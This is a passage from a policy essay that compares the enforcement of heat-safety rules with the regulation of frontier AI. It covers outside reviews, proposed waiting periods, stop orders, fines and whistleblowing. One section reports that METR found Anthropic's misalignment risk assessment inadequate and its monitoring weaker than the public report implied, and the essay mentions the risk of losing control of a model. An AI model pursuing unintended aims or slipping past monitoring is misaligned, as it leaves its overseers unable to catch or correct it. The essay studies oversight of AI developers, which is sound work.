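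A reviewer sees everything in the report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the company's reasoning, its conclusions and its reasons for withholding information. Subject to confidentiality rules, the reviewer is free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The timing limits what a review can prevent. Suppose Anthropic sends a report to its board on 1 June. The reviewer must receive it by 8 June and then has 30 days, so the opinion might appear on 8 July. By 1 June the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report and any plans that depend on it, and the models may already be on sale. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews completed before its board considers a report. Even then, the policy would not require the company to pause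 after a damning review.

The company also promises to commission a separate check, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This check will not assess whether the company's decisions were safe, just as confirming that a foreman read the heat meter every hour doesn't show whether the heat limit protects workers. The check can catch neglected duties, but a company that follows a weak policy will pass.

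### METR's review of a risk report

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody had intended. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

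METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. An inspector might decide that a crew was safe because the day was cool, although the site had no shade and an unreliable thermometer. The inspector would be right, but the workers would learn little about how safe they would be in July. As AI models become more capable, METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken unless Anthropic's evidence improves.

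The review also showed why access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see the examples, but they also show that a company's published report can give readers too favourable an impression without containing a false statement.

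METR cannot make Anthropic improve its methods or hold back a model. It can affect the company only by persuading others, such as employees, customers or legislators. Its opinion, like the results of the laboratory trials, also came late, about three months after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied.

### Proposals for a legal slowdown

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them work for companies that say they can't safely slow down alone. The letter is closer to a request for the means to slow down together than a demand to do so immediately.

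In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, as did Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

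The power to block training would go further than anything in California's or New York's law. It would act like a stop order on a building site, since the company could not resume just by rewriting its framework. The waiting period would resemble Qatar's midday ban, because it would apply without proof of danger. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by strengthening its models in several smaller steps.

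Much would depend on whom the law covered. Suppose one developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and has to wait 75 days, making no other progress in that time. If the rival must wait equally long when it reaches the same point, the leader keeps its 60-day lead. If the rival is in a country without such a law, it moves 15 days ahead. In practice the leader would lose less, because it could do other work while it waited. But the example shows why the employees asked for an international effort, and why companies under a national law would still have some of the fear that now discourages them from pausing.

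David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments that might ruin a newcomer, and a company near the front gains if the law slows everyone behind it. In February, Anthropic also dropped its own promise to pause, so critics can fairly ask why it now wants the government to impose delays on its competitors.

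But the plan would also restrict Anthropic and let officials stop its most valuable work. A waiting period for much stronger models would affect the leading companies first. Rival executives' support for the September call is weak evidence of their motives, because established companies would agree with one another whether they wanted to keep out newcomers or wanted to slow down and were afraid to do it alone.

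Whether the plan is regulatory capture depends on its details. A law that exempted small developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties, and had independent officials write the tests would be hard to use against newcomers. A law that let the largest companies design the tests, or made every developer pay for permanent evaluators, would fit Sacks's description. Amodei also gives up little by supporting the plan as long as the administration prefers companies to police themselves. Anthropic could make his support more convincing by voluntarily observing the waiting period whenever it is well ahead of its rivals. The company already promises to delay a model in some such cases, and it would risk little by adding a fixed number of days.

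## Which enforcement designs carry over from heat to AI

Amodei's proposed law is much like the stronger heat rules in that outsiders would measure the danger, evaluators would work on site, and officials could order a stop. But a measure that protects a bricklayer from heat may do little about a dangerous AI model, so it matters how similar the two problems are.

### How far the comparison holds

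The conditions that make heat limits give way also exist in AI. Whoever decides whether to stop loses money by stopping, rivals who carry on gain, and most of the harm falls on other people. The two cases differ most in whether the decision-maker is also at risk. A contractor in an air-conditioned office is safe from heat stroke, but an AI catastrophe could kill the executive who caused it. Even then, the executive would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

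Heat is much quicker to measure than an AI model's abilities. An inspector with a meter can show within an hour or so that a crew is working above the heat limit. An inspector at an AI laboratory could check whether staff had run the promised tests and switched on the promised safeguards, but couldn't measure the model's abilities on the spot. The record of heat inspections is therefore a fair guide to enforcing these testing and safeguard duties, but a poor guide to enforcing a threshold based on the model's abilities.

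Heat also injures people every summer, and researchers can count the injuries. California's heat rule had no visible effect on deaths in its first years, and the state had time to tighten it. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, so a government can't rely on starting with a weak rule and learning from the casualties. The best substitute is to count lesser failures. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the safety incidents and staff warnings it has reviewed, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the law defines an incident so narrowly that the count could be close to zero even if companies are careless.

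Farms and building sites are numerous, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI labs, so inspectors could visit every lab each week. Heat inspections may have worked partly by rumour, as growers who heard of a citation elsewhere put up shade before an inspector came. That effect would add little if inspectors already visited every AI company.

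Partial compliance also protects people less in AI. If nine growers in ten obey a heat rule, it protects about nine crews in ten. But a single AI developer that breaks a pause could endanger everyone, and if five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). A heat rule that cuts deaths by a third is a success, but a similar improvement in AI companies' behaviour might not be enough.

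Finally, buildings have to be built on site, so contractors in Qatar compete mainly with others under the same law. AI companies sell across borders, and some of their rivals answer to other governments. A heat rule that binds all local competitors is therefore weaker evidence of how a national AI law would work. The difference is one of degree, since Californian growers also compete with growers in Arizona and abroad.

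### Eight designs

Researchers don't yet know which parts of heat rules do the most good, so the ratings of the evidence below are judgments.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Heat evidence | Closest AI form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger read by an outsider | The decider picks a convenient reading | Good on misreadings, thin on behaviour | Evaluators the company doesn't choose |
| Frequent inspection | Nobody notices a breach | Moderate | Evaluators based inside the company |
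| Stop orders | Paying a fine and carrying on | Thin | Power to block training or release |
| Penalties scaled to the gain | Fines cheaper than stopping | Very thin | Fines based on turnover or computing costs |
| Cheaper stops | A fixed deadline or lost pay | Suggestive | Flexible contracts, safeguards built early |
| Right to stop or report | Those who see the danger keep quiet | Strong on the fear, weak on the remedy | Whistleblower protection |
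| Graded responses | One drastic step that nobody wants to take | Good on safety, poor on compliance | Tiered safeguards, limited release |
| One rule for all | Rivals gain from a stop | Suggestive | National law or international agreement |

### Outside readings and inspectors

The argument for having an outsider take the heat reading is that an employer can easily get a lower one. In Georgia, moving the instruments into the shade lowered the index by about four degrees on average, far more than the difference at issue in most disputes over a limit. An AI company can similarly get a more favorable result by choosing its own evaluator.

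As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. It also proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have money and access. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and use a rating and assignment system to discourage "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient evaluator.

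Companies can object that they understand their own models better than any outsider does, and they are often right, just as a foreman knows his site better than the weather service does. So the company should run the tests, but the outsider should choose them, watch some of them and interpret the results. A company with a good explanation for a worrying score would then have to persuade someone who gains nothing by accepting it.

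An evaluator also needs enough time. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government that disliked the requirement could therefore weaken it by leaving CAISI posts empty, without changing its text. California's heat rule lost much of its enforcement this way after 2017.

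The California results are the best evidence for frequent inspection, although the rule became clearer at the same time. Arizona may soon provide evidence about advice without enforcement. In April 2026 the state approved heat guidelines with no enforcement provisions, even though 15 of the 24 members of its own task force had asked for binding rules, the Arizona Daily Star reports. The state commission wants a report on the guidelines' effectiveness by the end of the year. A report after one summer won't settle much, but Arizona's experience is relevant because it was one of the states compared with California when California's rule appeared effective.

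Frequent inspection costs less in AI than in farming because there are only five frontier labs. But evaluators who spend every day inside one company may come to see its problems as its staff do, or hope to be hired by it. Governments could rotate them between companies and pay them from a common levy. Neither step would stop a company from hiding its most worrying work, so evaluators would also need to see which models it was training and how much computing power each was using.

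### Stop orders

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will stop at signs of trouble, by choice or because they have to. A stop order forces them to stop and, unlike a fine, removes the gain from carrying on. Amodei had already asked in June for a government power to block dangerous models, along with compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

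The closures of worksites in Qatar and California show that officials will use such a power, but leave its deterrent effect open.

A stop order also achieves less in AI if it covers only a model's release. When an inspector shuts a building site, the crew goes home and cools down. A blocked model stays on the company's computers, where staff can use it to build its successor and thieves can try to copy it. The order would have to cover training and use inside the company to remove a comparable share of the danger.

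The best objection to letting officials order a pause is that they will make mistakes. A contractor who loses a day to a faulty thermometer can make it up, but a developer wrongly stopped for three months may lose its place in the industry. Officials who know this may never use the power, just as juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. Making the first order short would reduce both problems. It might last two weeks and lapse unless an independent panel extended it, so an official could act on strong suspicion without risking a company's future.

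Someone also has to decide whether the order lapses or continues if the panel is late. Letting it lapse would reward the company for handing over evidence slowly, while continuing it would let an understaffed agency hold back a safe model indefinitely. A South Korean workplace bill from July 2025 took the stricter approach. It would have barred employers from resuming work after a stop for extreme weather until investigations and improvements were complete, and given workers a part in lifting the stop, according to Asia Business Daily. The bill was still in committee at the end of that August. For AI, the order could continue while the company still owed the panel evidence, but lapse if the panel had all the evidence and missed its deadline.

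### Setting real fines against a month's delay

To deter a company that thinks only of money, a fine needs a chance of detection of at least:

gain from carrying on / fine

For building sites, the Louisiana Division of Administration's *Considerations for the Calculation of Liquidated Damages* (2026), a guide for state contracts, suggests charging a contractor $2,300 for each day's delay on a job worth $12 million to $15 million. At that rate, thirty days' delay would cost $69,000. Heat rarely stops a site for a month at a stretch, but thirty lost days spread over a long job would cost the same. This total leaves out the contractor's other losses, such as idle wages and crane hire.

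There is no such price list for an AI company, so its figure is much more of a guess. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If revenue grew by the same amount every month, each month of the third quarter was three monthly increases above the matching month of the second, so the $5.4 billion difference is made up of nine increases of $600 million. If a month's pause costs Anthropic one of these increases, its expenses don't fall, and it catches up as soon as the pause ends, the pause costs $600 million. This ignores customers who leave for good and any lasting loss of ground in research.

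The maximum US fines for heat come from OSHA (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover in the preceding financial year and applies only to companies that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*), so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach $138 million. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the limit in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

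| Maximum fine for one violation | Amount | Assumed gain from a month | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, serious | $16,550 | $69,000 | 417% |
| OSHA, wilful or repeat | $165,514 | $69,000 | 42% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $600 million | 60,000% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $600 million | 20,000% |
| EU, imposed in 2026 | $138 million | $600 million | 435% |
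| EU, imposed in 2027 | $1.5 billion | $600 million | 40% |

If a company gains more from a violation than it would be fined, the fine wouldn't deter it even if it was certain to be caught. California's Attorney General would have to prove 600 separate violations for the fines to cancel the gain from a single month.

The result for California hardly depends on the guess about what a delay would cost. If a month's delay cost Anthropic only $60 million, the state's maximum penalty would still be 60 times too small. The European result depends on the guess much more. At $60 million, the 2026 penalty limit would deter if 43 per cent of violations were detected. If a delay instead drove away customers worth a quarter of Anthropic's monthly revenue, about $1.4 billion, even the 2027 limit would deter only if 94 per cent were detected. Such a loss is conceivable because Nolan reports that two customers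 supplied nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025 and that many of the largest have no long-term contract.

For a building site, the size of the fine matters less when the employer skips one stop at a time. A day's delay costs $2,300, so a $16,550 fine for a serious violation is enough to deter if 14 per cent of violations are detected. In the summer of 2026, South Korean officials visited about the same share of the workplaces they advised to stop work, though a visit doesn't always reveal a violation. But OSHA cuts the fine by 70 per cent for employers with 25 or fewer workers, to $4,965, which raises the necessary detection rate to 46 per cent. Small firms broke South Korea's heat rules more often than large ones, so such a discount weakens the fine where the problem may be worst.

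More inspections could therefore make existing heat fines effective, but no number of inspections would make California's AI fine outweigh what a company would lose from a month's delay. The fine is better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements. If a company could save $200,000 of staff time by not publishing a risk assessment, a $1 million fine would deter it at a detection rate of 20 per cent, and such violations are easy to detect because anybody can notice that a document is missing.

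Legislators have considered larger penalties. New York's original RAISE Act capped them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that never became law, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A 10 per cent penalty would reach $600 million only if the computing for one model cost $6 billion. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in all of 2025.

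A daily penalty would match the gain more closely. OSHA can charge up to $16,550 for each day that an employer fails to correct a cited hazard, generally for no more than 30 days. The maximum for 30 days is $496,500, seven times the assumed value of the month. An AI law could charge a share of the company's daily revenue for each day that it used a model without the promised safeguards.

Nobody knows what a delay is worth, as the guesswork above shows, but a regulator setting scaled fines needs only the right order of magnitude. California's limit is off by more than two orders of magnitude. A harder problem is that heat offers almost no evidence for large fines. California's employers seem to have improved when the average penalty was under $800. Water and shade are cheap, so a small fine and the prospect of an inspection may have been enough. An AI pause is expensive, and the California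 results don't show that inspectors could secure one with small fines.

### Making it cheaper to stop

Governments can also reduce what a stop costs. Chow reports that in June 2023, after a worker died on a Hong Kong university site during an amber heat warning, construction unions asked the government to take the lead in giving crews more time. When a government is the client, it can do this without passing a law because it writes the contracts.

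Suppose the contractor on the Louisiana job stops work for ten hot days and its 20 workers each earn $200 a day. Stopping costs it $23,000 in delay damages and $40,000 in wages, or $63,000 in total. If the client extends the deadline by ten days and the state pays half of the wages, the contractor's cost falls to $20,000. At OSHA's maximum penalty for a wilful violation, the detection rate needed to deter the contractor from working through the heat then falls from 38 to 12 per cent, so enforcement needs fewer inspectors.

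The deadline extension and the paid rest both matter. An extension alone moves the loss to the crew, and day labourers who lose their wages will want to keep working. The contractor will still hurry to finish if the crew is paid to rest but the deadline doesn't move. In August 2025 a South Korean lawmaker proposed adding heatwaves to the grounds on which workers may stop work and allowing the state and local governments to cover part of the lost wages. Asia Business Daily counted the proposal among four workplace safety bills stuck in committee that month.

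The evidence that relief changes behaviour comes mostly from people explaining why they don't stop work. Workers and subcontractors in several countries named deadlines and lost pay, and removing those pressures would probably make some difference. But they had reason to blame the terms of the contract, and a measured comparison of sites with and without extensions would be much more convincing.

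In AI, the deadlines come from investors, customers and the firms that supply computing power. Nolan puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Contracts could let a developer under an official stop order defer some payments or resell computing capacity. The developer could also use idle computers for safety tests or to run its existing models, so a pause in training would be less wasteful than leaving a building crew idle.

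But Anthropic could already afford a short pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover more than two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without any revenue. Investors would lose patience long before the money ran out, and the spending commitments will raise its expenses. Even so, it can't plausibly cite a lack of money as its reason for not pausing for a month. It would risk falling behind rivals, which a client can't prevent by extending a deadline.

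Paying developers to pause might also reward those that build dangerous models carelessly. Extending a public building deadline because of heat doesn't have this problem, since the contractor did not cause the heat. With AI, help should therefore go to measures that shorten every pause, such as safeguards that any company can use, and perhaps to small developers that a stop order would ruin.

### A right to stop or report

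Under heat rules, workers often don't use a right to stop if their employer can punish them for it. Trina David, an airline crew chief at Phoenix airport, told Arizona's safety officials that people won't take breaks offered "as needed" because "retaliation is real". In a South Korean poll in June 2025, 73.9 per cent of 1,000 office workers thought that employees should be able to refuse work during natural disasters, as did 78.8 per cent of those in construction. Yet most of the builders surveyed a year later had not felt able to ask for a stop, so public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

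A compulsory break for the whole crew avoids this difficulty because nobody has to ask for it. A right to stop is more useful as a backup for dangers the meter doesn't detect, such as a worker's thick clothing or existing illness.

The right to stop work carries over poorly from heat to AI. A bricklayer who stops work is out of danger at once, but an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model is no safer, and neither is anyone else if a colleague takes over. Reporting is more promising, because one person's evidence can lead to a halt across the whole company.

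SB 53 gives such a person more protection than a farm worker is likely to have. Under the text in AGORA, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter others from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a problem while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

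Fear of dismissal may also be weaker among AI engineers, who are scarce and can find other work more easily than a migrant on a building site. But part of their pay comes in shares, so a report that delays a valuable model can reduce their own wealth. This gives them a reason to keep quiet, as piece rates do for fruit pickers.

A developer could go further by letting designated safety staff hold a training run or a release for a few days while the board looked into their concerns. One mistaken or disgruntled employee could do serious damage with this power, since a three-day hold would cost $60 million at $600 million a month. To reduce that risk, the company could require three people to agree and limit how often they could use the power. It would then have a quick way to stop that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which none of the current frameworks described by the leading companies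 clearly provides.

### Graded responses

When the only response to reaching a limit is drastic, everyone has a reason to deny that conditions have reached it. Graduated steps make the early responses less disruptive. For heat, they also suit how the body copes, since a worker who rests for ten minutes at 32 °C may not need to stop for the day.

The 100 invented models that companies tested earlier show how steps could help with doubtful cases. Competition had raised the cost of a pause to 3 units, so pausing all 42 doubtful models cost 126, while releasing them did 120 units of expected harm. Suppose that the companies can instead release these models only to vetted users, at a cost of 1 unit each, and that this prevents 70 per cent of the harm. The total is:

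42 × 1 + 0.3 × 120 = 42 + 36 = 78

Limited release does better than both alternatives, even though the tests are no better than before. If it prevented only 30 per cent of the harm, the total would be 126 and the advantage would be gone, so it has to prevent more than that.

Steps can go wrong in two ways, both seen in Hong Kong. Employers can respond with token measures, such as the weak fans, and warnings can change too fast to follow. Chow reports that the authorities issued and cancelled an amber alert three times within five hours one Friday in 2023, and that industry leaders complained of confusion and disruption on building sites. A minimum duration for each warning would fix the second problem, but it would also cause some unnecessary rest.

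An AI model's abilities don't fall again as the temperature does, so a developer has less reason to move back and forth between steps. The greater danger is that the model stays on a low step while the developer waits for better evidence. A rule could move the model up automatically if the developer had not settled which step it belongs on within, say, 90 days. The developer would then bear the burden of slow tests, which it can speed up.

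Waiting periods can also have steps. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested for everyone, but Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals, which makes it a useful test of how much a leading developer will give up alone.

### One rule for all competitors

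All the other designs leave a developer worse off than a rival that escapes them. South Korea's ten largest builders showed that direct competitors can stop work on the same day, although they were following advice and had reputations to protect. The early years of California's heat rule show that a rule for everyone may achieve little without enforcement.

AI companies say they need a common rule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators inside its offices but will leave the rest of the slowdown until the whole industry joins. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan would find it hard to pause for long on its own, whatever its managers believe about the danger.

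A federal rule may not come soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which changes who writes any bill. But Parekh also notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal ones are at least as strict. Without that condition, a national rule could leave developers with weaker requirements than they have now.

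The strongest objection to a national AI law is that it would slow down careful American companies while foreign ones caught up. This is a serious problem for a long pause, and heat rules offer no solution because builders seldom face foreign competition. The objection is much weaker against inspection, whistleblower protection and safeguards that take days to apply, since these reduce a developer's lead only slightly. A compulsory wait is riskier than these measures but less risky than a long pause, and is safest when it is shorter than the lead over the nearest developer the law doesn't cover. Legislators would need an independent estimate of that lead, because the companies that would have to wait have a strong incentive to understate it.
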